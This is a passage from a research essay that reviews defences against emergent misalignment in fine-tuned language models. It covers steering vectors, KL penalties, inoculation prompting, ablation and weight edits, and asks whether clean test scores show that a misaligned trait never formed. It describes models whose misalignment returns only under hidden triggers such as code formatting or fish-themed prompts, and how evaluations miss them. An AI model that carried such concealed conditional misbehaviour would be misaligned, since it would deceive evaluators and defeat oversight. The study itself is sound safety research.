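| Insecure code | 4.0; 51.6 | 0.1; 51.3 | 0.4; 25.7 | 0.3; 52.8 |
| Legal advice | 25.3; 22.7 | 1.0; 3.9 | 2.2; 8.7 | 0.8; 21.7 |
| Medical advice | 19.8; 51.7 | 0.2; 29.7 | 1.6; 35.8 | 1.5; 52.4 |
| Security advice | 26.3; 16.8 | 1.8; 6.2 | 2.0; 6.6 | 1.3; 18.2 |

Kaczér and colleagues report that the evil vector and the KL penalty each reduce emergent misalignment by about 95%. Averaged over their four datasets, the reduction is 96.6% for the vector, 91.5% for the penalty and 94.3% for the selected examples. Each rate comes from a single run, so the small differences between methods mean little. Someone who saw only the first number in each cell of the results table couldn't tell which defence had used a direction.

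The narrow-task rates are more informative. The model trained on insecure code with the evil vector gave misaligned answers to general questions no more often than the untrained model, but still wrote insecure code as often as the undefended model. Weaker learning is therefore a poor explanation of that result. On legal advice, however, steering reduced the narrow behaviour even more than the KL penalty did, so weaker learning could explain much of the effect there. The same vector can therefore produce a match on general questions through selective prevention on one dataset and through something closer to general suppression on another.

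The KL penalty also restricts learning unrelated to malice. Kaczér and colleagues trained the model on an artificial form of algebra in which the operators swap meanings. Ordinary training reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the versions with swapped operators, while training with the penalty stayed at 0% to 1%. Steering with the evil vector didn't interfere with this task. But when they trained a smaller model on maths problems by reinforcement learning, steering at the same strength lowered its accuracy from 66% to 38%, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning raised it to 91%.

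These results undermine the inference from a match, but they don't refute the formation claim. A defence that isn't defined in terms of a direction may still work by stopping the model from using one. For instance, the selected harmless examples might keep the persona direction from becoming stronger. To find out, a researcher would have to measure how much the model relies on the direction under each defence.

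Even training on an unrelated task can provide some protection against misalignment. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 to distinguish its own news summaries from another model's. They then fine-tuned it on unpopular aesthetic preferences, which normally makes it misaligned. The self-recognition training reduced misalignment on all four measures. Training first on correct financial or medical advice, or on general knowledge, improved some measures and worsened others. Tagade and colleagues suggest that self-recognition training strengthens the model's ordinary character. Lower misalignment is consistent with both this account and the different one behind persona vectors.

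Two defended models can also score alike on a behavioural test but differ internally. In the main experiments of Grant and colleagues, the evil score was 33.3 after preventative steering and 31.6 after inoculation prompting. With the defences switched off, however, the two models' activations had shifted in opposite directions along the evil vector, which supposedly explains the trait. The steered model's activations were below the original model's, while the inoculated model's were 2.2 units above.

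### Clean answers until the right cue appears

A model can also pass a test because the questions leave out the context in which it misbehaves. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied this in models that seemed to have lost their emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat, then asked the eight standard questions with and without a system prompt that told the model to format its answer as a Python string. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, 22.3% of answers were misaligned with the prompt and fewer than 0.4% without it. The rate without the prompt stayed below 0.4% even at 90% insecure code.

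The cue can be a topic as well as a format. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes that contained poison only when the dish included fish. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the trained GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when they changed the setting of an "I feel bored" prompt from a road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned. The trained model also did as well as the original on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, so that standard benchmark wouldn't have revealed the problem either.

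Later training on harmless data had a similar effect. After 10,000 examples of good behaviour, a model previously trained on insecure code was almost never misaligned on the standard questions. With the coding prompt, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times as high. Much less misalignment remained than in the mixing experiment, so a hidden failure isn't necessarily large.

Dubiński and colleagues also revisited the control in which insecure code appears as material for a security course. GPT-4.1 models trained on this data gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, as in the original work. When the questions came with a note about preparing class materials, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note, and GPT-4o showed almost no effect. In GPT-4.1, the educational framing made the misalignment conditional instead of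 preventing it altogether.

Inoculation prompting produced the least predictable triggers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 harmless examples and 90 answers that match details of Hitler's biography, all 90 in a distinctive format. When asked for its name in that format, the model identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time. Adding an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying to the training prompt removed most of this behaviour, but restoring the instruction at test time raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from 0% to 90% across training seeds, so the absence of the behaviour in one trained model doesn't show that the method reliably prevents it.

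Their explanation is that fine-tuning lowers the loss both by changing how the model behaves in general and by teaching it to behave differently when particular features are present. A defence can remove most of the general change and leave the conditional one. When those features are present, the model again misbehaves broadly, giving bad advice and expressing extreme views on subjects far from the training data.

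Mixing in selected harmless examples is a form of data mixing, so the 94.3% reduction might partly reflect misbehaviour that now appears only when a cue is present. This defence could therefore score the same as preventative steering on general questions, but for a different reason.

### Do activation interventions hide triggers too?

Dubiński and colleagues tested data mixing, later training on harmless data, and inoculation prompting. They left preventative steering out of scope and did not test concept ablation. Their results show that a model can score clean and still have a conditional trait, but they do not show that activation interventions produce such traits.

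A steering vector isn't text, so a user can't type it by accident, as they might type some words of an inoculation prompt. But the model could still learn to treat the format and subject of the harmful examples as cues while the vector is present. Some ordinary prompts may also move activations in the vector's direction and so act as a weak substitute for it. A researcher could look for these by ranking harmless prompts by the projection of their activations onto the vector and testing the highest-ranked ones.

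The clearest measurements come from Grant and colleagues, whose steered model was much less evil under a new system prompt than under the training prompt. Steering removed 64% of the evil that the undefended model showed under the training prompt, and 94% of what it showed under the new one. A researcher who had tested only with the new prompt would have reported a near match with the original model.

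A random vector of the same length didn't have this effect. The score of the model trained with it fell by 5.3 points when the prompt changed, about as much as the undefended model's. So the sensitivity to context doesn't come from simply adding a vector during training. The evil vector may remove most of the general tendency, leaving mainly the part tied to the training context.

Some sensitivity to the prompt appears even in models trained without a defence. Riché and Warncke call a trait conditionalized to a pattern if it is much stronger with that pattern than across varied prompts without it. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, they trained a model on insecure code with Qwen's default system prompt and tested it with "You are a helpful assistant." It was significantly less misaligned than a model tested with the same prompt it was trained on. They used only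 one seed per condition, but the result is a good reason to test both arms under the exact training prompt as well as under new ones.

Riché and colleagues searched for triggers more systematically. Their own method, the inoculation adapter, is a LoRA adapter that already produces the unwanted trait. The developer attaches it, frozen, during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. The researchers asked each model 48 questions, 40 times each, under several kinds of harmless system prompt. Some prompts negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure or reused its keywords. Others set a scene related to the training data, such as a job in an adventure sports shop.

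Inoculation prompting left triggers of all these kinds, while the basic adapter added none that the tests could detect. Of two variants that let the model adjust the adapter's strength, one left weak triggers and the other left clear ones. Riché and colleagues also tried such prompts on models trained with preventative steering and concept ablation, and describe the conclusions as similar. That summary can't replace a trigger rate for each method, especially since small changes to the adapter made a visible difference. A developer who uses an activation intervention should run these prompts on the resulting model.

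### How much a clean score rules out

Even if no context hides the misbehaviour, a clean score allows more of it than one might expect. Suppose that a researcher tests 83 clusters of prompts, each made up of paraphrases of one question, and finds no misaligned answer in any of them. If a share p of all such clusters would produce a failure, the probability of seeing none in 83 independent clusters is (1 − p)^83. This stays above 5% until p reaches

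1 − 0.05^(1/83) ≈ 3.5%.

The rule of three, a common shortcut, puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 3 divided by the number of trials. For 83 clean clusters, that is about 3.6%, so the result is compatible with failures in roughly one cluster in 28.

The calculation counts clusters because answers to the same question tend to succeed or fail together. In the model that Dubiński and colleagues trained on 10,000 good examples, most of the remaining misalignment under the coding prompt came from two of the eight questions. A researcher who sampled each of the 83 clusters 100 times and treated the 8,300 answers as independent would get an upper limit of 0.04% instead of 3.6%. With eight questions and no failures, the limit is 31% of questions, no matter how many times the researcher repeats each one. Riché and colleagues acknowledge that their confidence intervals treat repeated answers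 to 48 questions as independent.

The limit also applies only to the population the researcher drew the prompts from. Suppose that 1% of real prompts ask for code-like formatting, and that a model fails on 22.3% of those and never on anything else. Its overall failure rate is 0.22%, and a random sample of 83 clusters would contain no failures 83% of the time. A larger random sample would help, but testing code-like prompts directly would take far fewer prompts.

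Failing to find a difference between two models doesn't show that they match, since a small enough test will rarely find one. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* uses a better approach, equivalence testing, which tests whether the difference is smaller than a margin the researcher chooses. It reports that inoculation had the same effect on models with different pretraining to within 3 percentage points. Inoculation lowered misalignment from about 7% to 0.2% or 0.3%, so this margin is fairly wide even for comparing reductions. It would be too wide for comparing the remaining rates, because a model with 2.5% misaligned answers would count as equivalent to one with 0.2%.

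Now suppose that the match is real. How much should it raise confidence that the direction was the route? Let the probability of a match be 0.95 if the direction was the route and 0.6 if a rival history is true. These numbers are invented, but the second has to be fairly high because all the rivals can produce a match. Starting from even odds, the probability that the direction was the route becomes

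0.95 / (0.95 + 0.6) ≈ 61%.

If all five histories start at 20% and each of the four rivals has a 0.6 chance of producing a match, a match raises the probability of the remaining history to only 28%.

Asking more questions of the same kind adds little, because the results are not independent. A model that misbehaves only in code-like contexts would pass every such test for the same reason that it passed the first. Seven matches of this strength would raise a probability of 50% to over 95% only if they were independent. The researcher needs tests that a model with a rival history would probably fail.

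### How far severe testing can go

Someone who trusts behavioural evidence could fairly object that these calculations assume easy tests. Scientists often learn about hidden mechanisms from behaviour by looking for conditions under which rival explanations would fail. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if a false claim would probably fail it. A model that shows no unwanted behaviour across thousands of varied prompts, under the training prompt and against an adversary that knows the training data, has passed a much more severe test than eight standard questions.

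Riché and colleagues ran part of such a test. They gave an automated auditor, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a description of the unwanted trait and of the training domain. The auditor held 20 conversations of ten turns with each of several models, trying to elicit harmful behaviour without directly asking for it. The researchers kept the 50 prompts per model that had elicited the most harm and tried the combined set on every model. For models trained with the basic adapter, these prompts didn't raise misalignment significantly above the level before fine-tuning. The researchers call this weak evidence that few or no hidden triggers remain, which seems right, since the audit covered only two training setups.

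The severity of a test depends on what the tester knows. Dubiński and colleagues point out that someone who doesn't know which data were harmful is unlikely to guess the cues. A developer who fine-tunes on one known dataset can use its format and subjects to decide what to try, which is much harder for a developer who trains on data from many teams and outside suppliers.

Different tests also rule out different histories. All five histories predict clean answers to standard questions, but at least in their simplest forms, they predict different results on three other measurements.

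| What happened in training | Questions in the training format | Harmless skill taught by the same data | Trait the original model already shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direction was the route | Clean | Learned | Stays at its original level |
| Another route, also suppressed | Clean | Learned | Stays at its original level |
| Weaker learning in general | Clean | Learned poorly | Stays at its original level |
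| Misbehaviour only in some contexts | Misaligned | Learned | Stays at its original level |
| Pushing back too hard | Clean | Learned | Falls below its original level |

Severe testing can therefore make three of the rivals unlikely, but it can't separate the direction from another route that the intervention also suppressed, because the rows for those two histories are identical. Suppose a model passes all three tests, and that this result has a 95% chance under each of the first two histories and a 5% chance under each of the last three. If all five histories were equally likely at the start, the probability that the direction was the route rises from 20% to 46%. Even perfect tests of this kind would raise it only to 50%.

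The second route is a realistic possibility because a vector can block changes that its label doesn't mention. The hallucination vector of Tang and colleagues, for example, blocked changes in harmful compliance. To rule the route out, a researcher has to change the intervention or look inside the model, because further prompts to the same finished model won't help.

### What behaviour can establish and refute

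Behaviour is still the right evidence for the prevention claim. If models trained with the intervention misbehave less than models trained without it, across several seeds and on a well-chosen set of prompts, the intervention prevented misbehaviour on prompts of that kind. If testing includes prompts from the training context and a determined search for triggers, the claim covers more of what a developer cares about.

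Behavioural tests are also useful for refuting stronger claims. If a model shows no misalignment on standard questions but does when the prompt resembles the training data, the intervention didn't prevent the trait from forming. This conclusion needs controls, because a strange prompt might make any model misbehave. Dubiński and colleagues tried their inoculation triggers on the original model and on a model trained on secure code, and neither became misaligned under the harmless prompts. Misalignment that develops despite a complete ablation is also evidence against the claim that the ablated direction is responsible for it. The third of the misalignment that remained in Drake and Eberstadt's insecure-code run may be such evidence.

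A claim that a trained model's behaviour matches the original's should name the measures used, because the model can match on one measure of self-knowledge and differ sharply on another. Tagade and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 after training on insecure code. When they asked "Who are you?", it gave mostly accurate and consistent answers, but its answers became erratic when they asked for a Python string. Its ability to recognize its own summaries had also fallen to about chance, even though that test contained no coding cue.

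### Tests on which the histories disagree

A good test starts with the choice of training data. Riché and colleagues object to the usual design, in which the model should learn a narrow habit, such as giving bad medical advice, without becoming broadly misaligned. Any method that limits generalization, including the KL penalty, does well on this test. They instead teach the model two traits that both generalize, and test whether the defence can block only one.

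In one setup, the training data was dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The model should learn to speak French in general without becoming misaligned. A defence that weakens learning will lose much of the French, and one that confines the new behaviour to the training domain will lose the French elsewhere. Averaged over nine setups, the KL penalty and concept ablation were worse than preventative steering or inoculation prompting at suppressing unwanted behaviour while retaining the intended behaviour. The confidence intervals are wide and results varied a lot between setups, so these averages don't establish how well concept ablation works in general.

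Conflicting cues can test whether a trait depends on a persona or on a context. Suppose that every harmful training example has both a malicious tone and an unusual format, while harmless examples have neither. Because the two cues always appear together in training, the researcher tests them separately afterwards with four kinds of prompt: neither cue, only the format, only a malicious character, or both. If the intervention kept the model from learning the trait, even conditionally, the format alone should have no effect, and the malicious character should have no more effect than it does in the original model. If the format alone brings the misbehaviour back, the model has learned it conditionally. The undefended model needs the same test, because if a cue has no effect there, its lack of effect in the defended model is little evidence that the defence worked.

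Tests of training-context triggers should be equally systematic. Researchers can vary the system prompt, answer format, subject and wording separately, then combine them. Comparison with an undefended model matters because it shows how much the defence helped. Dubiński and colleagues cite GPT-4o trained only on insecure code, whose misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when questions evoked a coding context. A defended model that gave 20% misaligned answers under the same cues would still have a serious problem, but the defence would have removed more than two thirds of the conditional misbehaviour. Researchers can use the same prompts to test models whose weights they have edited.

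The most informative tests use conditions under which one route should matter more than another. Nadaf describes such a case from Drake and Eberstadt's experiments on insecure code. As the rank of the LoRA adapter increases, the change in activations becomes less aligned with the persona direction, and under full fine-tuning it points slightly the other way. If training builds misalignment through this direction, ablating it should prevent a large share of the misalignment at low rank and much less at high rank. If ablation only weakened learning in general, there would be no obvious reason to expect this pattern. The test needs data that cause misalignment at every rank, which insecure code doesn't. Bad medical advice might be a better choice, provided that its activation change also becomes less aligned with the persona direction as rank increases.

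The researcher can also test a suspected second route. For the hallucination vector, this would mean removing its component along a refusal direction and repeating the training. If the adjusted vector no longer reduces compliance with harmful requests, the original one probably worked by acting on refusal. If it still reduces compliance, that explanation becomes less likely, although the vector could still be suppressing another route that nobody has thought to test.

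## Looking in the weights for what was prevented

The weights might reveal which route to misbehaviour ordinary training would have taken, which behavioural tests can't show. If two training runs, one with the intervention and one without, start from the same weights and use the same data in the same order, a researcher can compare how their weights changed and look for something that ordinary training built and the intervention prevented. But most of what training changes is unrelated to misalignment, and the simplest measurements can miss the part that is related.

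### Comparing two weight changes

Let ΔW be the change that training makes to one weight matrix. We can measure its size with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This measure is crude but can be informative. In the two-cue model, ordinary training changes the weights by (0.3, 0.1), which has a norm of 0.32, while training with the strong cue x1 ablated changes them by (0, 1), which has a norm of 1. Both models fit the data, but the ablated one needed a change about three times as large. If an ablated language model has an unusually large weight change, it may have learned the same behaviour in a way that requires more change to the weights, while an unusually small change suggests that it learned less.

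The researcher can measure how concentrated the change is with singular value decomposition, which splits ΔW into pieces ordered by size. Each piece responds to one input direction and produces output along one direction. If a few pieces make up nearly all of ΔW, the change is approximately low rank.

For a direction v of length 1, two ratios show how much of the change involves v:

share written along v = ‖vᵀΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖²

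share read from v = ‖ΔWv‖² / ‖ΔW‖².

Suppose ΔW has rows (0, 3) and (4, 0), and v is (1, 0). Then vᵀΔW is (0, 3) and ΔWv is (0, 4), so by squared norm, 36% of the change writes along v and 64% reads from it. In a model with 5,120 dimensions, each share would be about 0.02% for a random change.

As the earlier algebra showed, ablation blocks the gradient that would train later weights to respond to v. In the ablated arm, a read share near zero in matrices that directly receive the ablated activation therefore mostly confirms that the hook ran. It is more informative to measure how much ordinary training changed the reading of v, and where learning occurred instead in the ablated arm.

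The remaining measurement is the activation shift. The researcher runs the same texts through the original model and each fine-tuned one, then takes the difference between their average activations. Because the texts are the same, the difference comes from the weights. Zhang and colleagues measured shifts on the training prompts and on unrelated evaluation questions, and found that narrow fine-tuning shifted activations in similar directions on both. Both kinds of text are useful because an arm that learned only the narrow task should show most of its shift on the training prompts.

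### Where weight comparisons mislead

LoRA stores each weight change as a product BA, and many pairs of factors give the same product. If B and A were single numbers, for example, B = 2 and A = 3 would give the same change as B = 6 and A = 1. Two arms can therefore produce identical models with different B matrices, so researchers should multiply the factors before comparing the arms.

A more serious problem, which also affects the weight-gradient projection, is that a weight change can raise the activation along v without writing along v. Suppose a later layer already turns each unit of some direction u into five units of v. If training adds one unit of u, the activation along v rises by five units, but the share of the change written along v is zero. The raw basis misses this change because it doesn't account for later layers.

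A better measure uses the gradient of v·h with respect to the weights, which gives the sensitivity of the activation along v to each weight. The researcher multiplies each entry of the gradient by the corresponding entry of ΔW and adds up the results. The sum estimates how much the whole weight change raises the activation along v, including by indirect routes. Nadaf describes this gradient, which takes one backward pass per prompt, but didn't compute it. The sum is only a first-order estimate, so the researcher should check it against the activation shift that the full weight change produces.

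Activations also vary far more along some directions than others, which can make unrelated directions look alike. Drake and Eberstadt compared misalignment directions from models trained on risky financial advice and on extreme sports advice. The raw cosine between the directions was 0.57, but it fell to 0.04 after whitening, which rescales the space so that activations vary equally in every direction.

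Finally, two ordinary runs differ from each other. When Drake and Eberstadt estimated the insecure-code direction separately for LoRA models trained with different seeds, the cosines between the estimates were 0.75 to 0.84. A cosine of 0.8 between an ordinary arm and an ablated arm would therefore be unremarkable. Using the same seed removes some of this variation, but the intervention introduces small differences at the first step, and small differences grow over training. The researcher needs two distances for reference, one between ordinary arms with different seeds and one between an ordinary arm and a matched random control with the same seed.

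Activation shifts may be more comparable across runs than weights are. Nadaf measured them in three misaligned models that Turner and colleagues published in 2025, each trained on a different kind of bad advice. After Nadaf removed the part common to all three, the shifts still had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters.

### The same code, with and without a rank limit

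Drake and Eberstadt compared models fine-tuned on the same insecure code using different methods. For each model, they measured the cosine between the activation shift and the persona direction.

| Training method | Cosine of the shift with the persona direction | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | +0.17 | 10.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | +0.11 | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | +0.05 | 1.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.10 | 0.3% |

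As the formation claim predicts, the more a model moved towards the persona, the more it misbehaved. The fully fine-tuned model moved away from the persona and hardly misbehaved. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to build a dedicated mechanism for insecure code, so it uses an existing persona.

Two details weaken the pattern. The persona direction was derived from misaligned LoRA models, which partly explains the positive cosine for LoRA. Full fine-tuning also seems to move this model away from the persona whether or not the code is secure. Averaged over four seeds, the cosine was −0.073 for insecure code and −0.065 for secure code, which teaches nothing harmful.

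The cleaner comparison is between LoRA models trained on insecure and secure code. In the instruction-tuned model, the cosine was +0.11 for insecure code and about zero for secure code. The weight changes showed the same contrast. Their component along the persona direction was 3.7 times as large as along a random direction for insecure code, and 1.7 times as large for secure code. With full fine-tuning, the ratios were 1.4 for insecure code and 1.5 for secure code.

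Even at rank 1, only about 3% of the squared length of the activation shift lay along the persona direction. Much more of the shift was generic. In the instruction-tuned models, the shift had a cosine of about 0.75 to 0.80 with the direction back towards the base model (the version before instruction tuning), whether the fine-tuning code was secure or insecure. Comparing a fine-tuned model only with its starting point would mix this general drift with the effects of the harmful data. Researchers can subtract the drift if they also train a model on harmless data.

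### Truncating an update and shrinking it

A researcher can also test which part of a weight change matters by deleting the rest. Drake and Eberstadt took the weight change from full fine-tuning of their 32B model on bad medical advice, kept only the R largest pieces of each matrix, and tested the resulting model. Misalignment rose steadily as R increased, reaching nearly the fully fine-tuned model's rate of about 22%. The same procedure on a model trained on good medical advice produced almost no misalignment. They conclude that the medical misalignment is spread over many pieces of the update.

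This is evidence against the idea that training adds one small weight change corresponding to a persona. A single direction in the activations could still be responsible for the misalignment, because many separate weight changes can push activations the same way. Ablating one direction in the same kind of model had cut misalignment by more than half. The recovery curve could also reflect how much of the training survives at each rank. Plotting the rate of bad medical advice alongside the curve would show whether the broad behaviour needs more of the update than the narrow one.

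The truncation test was inconclusive on insecure code, because the truncated models gave at most 1.5% misaligned answers and so did models trained on secure code. Drake and Eberstadt also measured the activation shift at each rank, to check whether full fine-tuning had built up the persona and then hidden it under later changes. The shift's cosine with the persona direction was about −0.12 for the largest piece of the update alone and −0.08 for the whole update, and it was negative at every rank they tried. This is reasonable evidence against hidden persona use in this model, although a persona component among the smallest pieces would be hard to detect this way.

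They also tested whether the size of the update explains why full fine-tuning on code stays narrow. They added a penalty to the loss,

λ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

which discourages the weights θ from moving far from their starting values θ₀.

| Penalty λ | Misaligned answers | Insecure code | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 9.9% | 59% |
| 0.0001 | 0.75% | 1.1% | 90% |
| 0.001 | 0.62% | 0.0% | 99% |
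| 0.01 | 1.12% | 0.0% | 99% |

Misalignment stayed near zero throughout, so forcing the update to be small didn't push the model into using the persona. That answers Drake and Eberstadt's question clearly enough for one seed. The table isn't evidence about prevention, because there was almost no misalignment to prevent even without the penalty, and the stronger penalties also stopped the model from learning to write insecure code. Training on bad medical advice with the same penalty would show whether a small update can still produce broad misalignment.

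### Does −7.0 mean prevention?

Grant and colleagues switched off all defences and found that training had shifted the average activation along the evil vector by +5.7 in the undefended model, +2.2 in the model trained with inoculation prompting and −7.0 in the model trained with preventative steering.

If steering had only kept the model from learning evil, the shift would be close to zero. The inoculated model roughly fits that description, since it moved in the same direction as the undefended model but less than half as far. The steered model learned a large shift in the opposite direction, ending further from the original than the undefended model did.

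The result is therefore overcompensation. The prevention claim still holds, because it concerns only the finished model's behaviour, which did improve. But the steered arm does not show the model with this direction left out of its training. An arm that did would have a shift near zero and would be a much better stand-in for the missing piece of the learning counterfactual.

The behaviour doesn't follow the activation closely either. The steered model has a lower average activation along the evil vector than the original model, yet its evil score is 33.3, while the original's is close to zero. Some of its remaining evil behaviour must come from something the average doesn't capture, such as later layers that respond more strongly to the vector, a few tokens with high activations, or another direction.

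Training on harmless data with the same vector could show how much of the −7.0 depends on the malicious data. In the one-dimensional steering example, the final activation equals the push from the data minus the dose. If the undefended shift of +5.7 is the push from the data, the vector must have contributed −12.7, and the harmless run should end near −12.7. If it did, the model would be reacting to the vector in the same way whatever it was learning, and the negative shift would not be evidence about how evil forms. A result near zero would mean that the compensation depends on the malicious data.

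### Editing the weights afterwards

A developer who believes that misalignment lies in a particular subspace might train normally and then remove that subspace from the weights. Nadaf tried this in three ways, and none worked. All three edits changed the output matrices of the attention and feed-forward blocks so that the blocks could no longer write along the chosen direction or subspace. Nadaf judged the results by a log-probability margin, the log-probability of a fixed misaligned answer minus that of a fixed aligned one, measured in nats (units of natural logarithm). Nadaf did not have the edited models generate text for a judge to score.

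Nadaf used the separability edit to test whether a general disposition to be misaligned exists apart from the ability to portray a villain. He estimated a direction for each, removed the villain component from the disposition direction, and edited the original model's output matrices to delete the direction that remained. If the two were separable, misalignment should have fallen much more than villain-writing. The margin for misaligned answers fell by 0.23 nats and the margin for villain-writing by 0.46, a difference well within the noise.

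For the subtraction edit, Nadaf removed the persona component from the weight change that fine-tuning had made in the three published misaligned models. That component was only 0.3% of the change. Fine-tuning had raised the margin for misaligned answers by about 30 nats, and the subtraction lowered it by 0.03 to 0.15 nats. In two of the three models, the narrow behaviour fell more than the broad one.

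The 0.3% is close to what chance would give. A random twelve-dimensional subspace, the size Nadaf used, would hold about 12/5120, or 0.23%, of the squared size of an update. If Nadaf's percentage is also a share of squared size, ordinary fine-tuning barely favoured writing along the persona subspace. This fits the earlier result that blocking such writes in the weight gradient changed nothing. Training may raise the persona indirectly, in the way that u became v above, or it may not need to raise it much. In either case, subtracting so small a component was unlikely to have much effect.

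The restoration test was meant to distinguish removing a trait from hiding it. Nadaf cut the persona subspace out of six output matrices in the original model, then added the leading persona direction back to the activations at increasing doses. If the edit had removed the trait, bringing misalignment back should have taken a larger dose. The threshold for misalignment was a 4-nat rise in the margin over its level at zero dose, and both the edited and the unedited model reached it at a dose of 0.15. At higher doses, the edited model responded slightly more steeply. Adding a random direction never reached the threshold. When Nadaf extracted the persona direction again from the edited model, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace the edit had removed.

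Nadaf interprets this as suppression without removal, but the experiment's design made the result almost inevitable. The edit changed what six matrices write to the residual stream. The injection adds the direction to the stream directly, and the edit left every matrix that reads from the stream unchanged. The other 90 output matrices could also still write along the subspace, which is probably why the direction could still be extracted. No training followed the edit, so the direction must have been present throughout rather than regrown.

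Nadaf also gave the edited model an inoculation-style prompt, with no injection. According to the paper's main text, the margin rose past the threshold, but according to its appendix, the threshold was not reached. There is also no run of the unedited model with the same prompt, and a prompt that invites bad behaviour might raise the margin in any model. The experiments on conditional misalignment are much better evidence that a trigger brings the behaviour back.

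These edits test removal after training. Two of them, including the restoration test, changed a model that had never learned to misbehave, so they can't show what an intervention during training would have prevented. The subtraction edit does target a learned change, but it tests whether a finished model still depends on one component. Removal after training and removal throughout training can give opposite results, so the failure of Nadaf's edits is not evidence against Nadaf's success in preventing misalignment during training.

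### Forbidding a fine-tune to write in one place

Nadaf's write constraint tests prevention. From the weight changes of the three published models, Nadaf estimated an eight-dimensional subspace, the "write core", in which all of them had written heavily. Nadaf then trained a new model on bad financial advice, removing the write core from the gradient at every step. A second arm had a random eight-dimensional subspace removed instead, and a third was trained without any constraint. All three arms used the same seed and saw the same batches in the same order.

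In the unconstrained arm, 17.1% of the squared size of the B factors lay in the write core, about a hundred times the chance level. With the constraint, the share was 0.08%. The 17.1% depends partly on how training divided each change between B and A. The near-zero figure is more reliable, because if B has no component in the core, neither does the product BA.

| Arm | Margin for misaligned answers | Margin for villain-writing | Misaligned answers |
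|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | −34.61 | 9.31 | 22.6% |
| Write core removed | −35.15 | 3.50 | 20.9% |
| Random subspace removed | −34.76 | 9.56 | not scored |

The constraint lowered the margin for misaligned answers by 0.54 nats, compared with 0.15 for the random subspace. Nadaf considers this reduction specific to the write core. That may be right, though the p-value is 0.052 when prompts are the unit of analysis. The reduction is also tiny next to the 30 nats that fine-tuning added in the published models, and the fall from 22.6% to 20.9% is smaller than the uncertainty expected from 700 answers per arm.

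The margin for villain-writing, which covers villain dialogue, explanations of malware and critiques of secure code, fell much more, by 62%. The constraint thus removed a good part of the model's readiness to portray a bad character when asked, but left nearly all of its misalignment. Nadaf had required in advance that the reduction in misalignment exceed the loss in villain-writing, and it didn't. A weaker constraint might separate the two effects, but Nadaf tested only the full-strength one.

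Three independent training runs all wrote heavily in this subspace, and so did a fourth without the block. With the subspace blocked, the fourth run produced a model that was almost as misaligned. For the formation claim, this means that heavy use of a subspace in ordinary training is poor evidence that training depends on it. The result isn't direct evidence against the persona direction, because nobody has measured how much the write core overlaps with the persona subspace in the activations.

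### Narrow and broad solutions

The weights should also help show whether an intervention led to a narrow solution or a broad one. Soligo, Turner and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* that ordinary training tends to produce the broad solution, which has a lower loss. If ablating a direction makes the broad solution unavailable or harder to learn, training may produce the narrow one instead. The finished model should then have learned only the narrow habit, with a somewhat higher loss or a larger weight change.

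Zhang and colleagues changed the learning-rate schedule but didn't find a narrow solution. They point out that their runs may all have reached the same minimum, or different minima that are all misaligned. Comparing the weights of those runs, and the loss on the path between them, could show which happened.

A measurement by Drake and Eberstadt could identify a narrow solution more directly. They added the persona direction to a model's activations and recorded how steeply the training loss changed. In the original 32B model, adding the persona lowered the loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52. After full fine-tuning on that code, the slope was about −0.004, so the model had learned to write insecure code in a way that adding the persona barely improved.

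Models trained on overtly bad advice were different. At the end of full fine-tuning, the slope's magnitude was 0.106 for extreme sports advice, 0.130 for financial advice and 0.150 for medical advice. Their misalignment rates were 6.4%, 13.9% and 21.7%, respectively. Four datasets with one seed each can't establish a general relationship between slope and misalignment, and the slope measures only how the loss responds to the persona. The original model's slope on secure code was −0.37, so even a large slope doesn't show that the data is malicious.

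The same test in an ablated arm would help distinguish two explanations that predict the same behaviour on general questions. If the model learned too little from insecure code, its slope should still be near −0.52, because the persona would still help it predict the training answers, whereas if it learned the task in a narrow way, the slope should be near zero. The scores for Nadaf's ablated model no longer showed the narrow behaviour, so a comparable measurement on the financial advice would help determine whether that model learned anything.

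### Never formed, or formed but hidden

A model that doesn't show the trait may never have learned it, or may have learned it but now suppress it. To tell these apart, a researcher can try to bring the trait back and see how hard that is.

One way is to run the released arm described earlier, count the steps until misalignment reaches, say, half its ordinary level, and compare that count with the original model's when trained on the same data. A model with a hidden trait should get there sooner, because most of the change has already happened, while a model that overcompensated should take longer. In the one-dimensional example, the ordinary model starts at 0 and the steered one at −1, and both move toward 1. If the remaining distance halves at a steady rate, the ordinary model reaches 0.5 after one halving and the steered model after two.

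Grant and colleagues' steered models would be good to study because the gradient from the malicious data points back towards evil once the vector is off. The gradient's average cosine with the evil vector rose over training, as it did on the 7B model. It went from 0.019 to 0.037 on Qwen3-4B-Instruct and from 0.011 to 0.026 on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

Relearning speed can mislead if the researcher reuses the original data. A model that has already learned the narrow task has little error left, so it may relearn slowly or not at all, as in the two-cue model. Training may also move the model toward a broad solution because it has a lower loss, even if the model never had the trait. A different harmful dataset is a better test, such as medical advice for a model trained on financial advice. Nadaf found that training on either dataset raised the margin for misaligned answers to questions from the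 other, so a hidden trait has a fair chance of showing up. An arm trained with a random direction ablated controls for the possibility that fine-tuning makes any later change easier.

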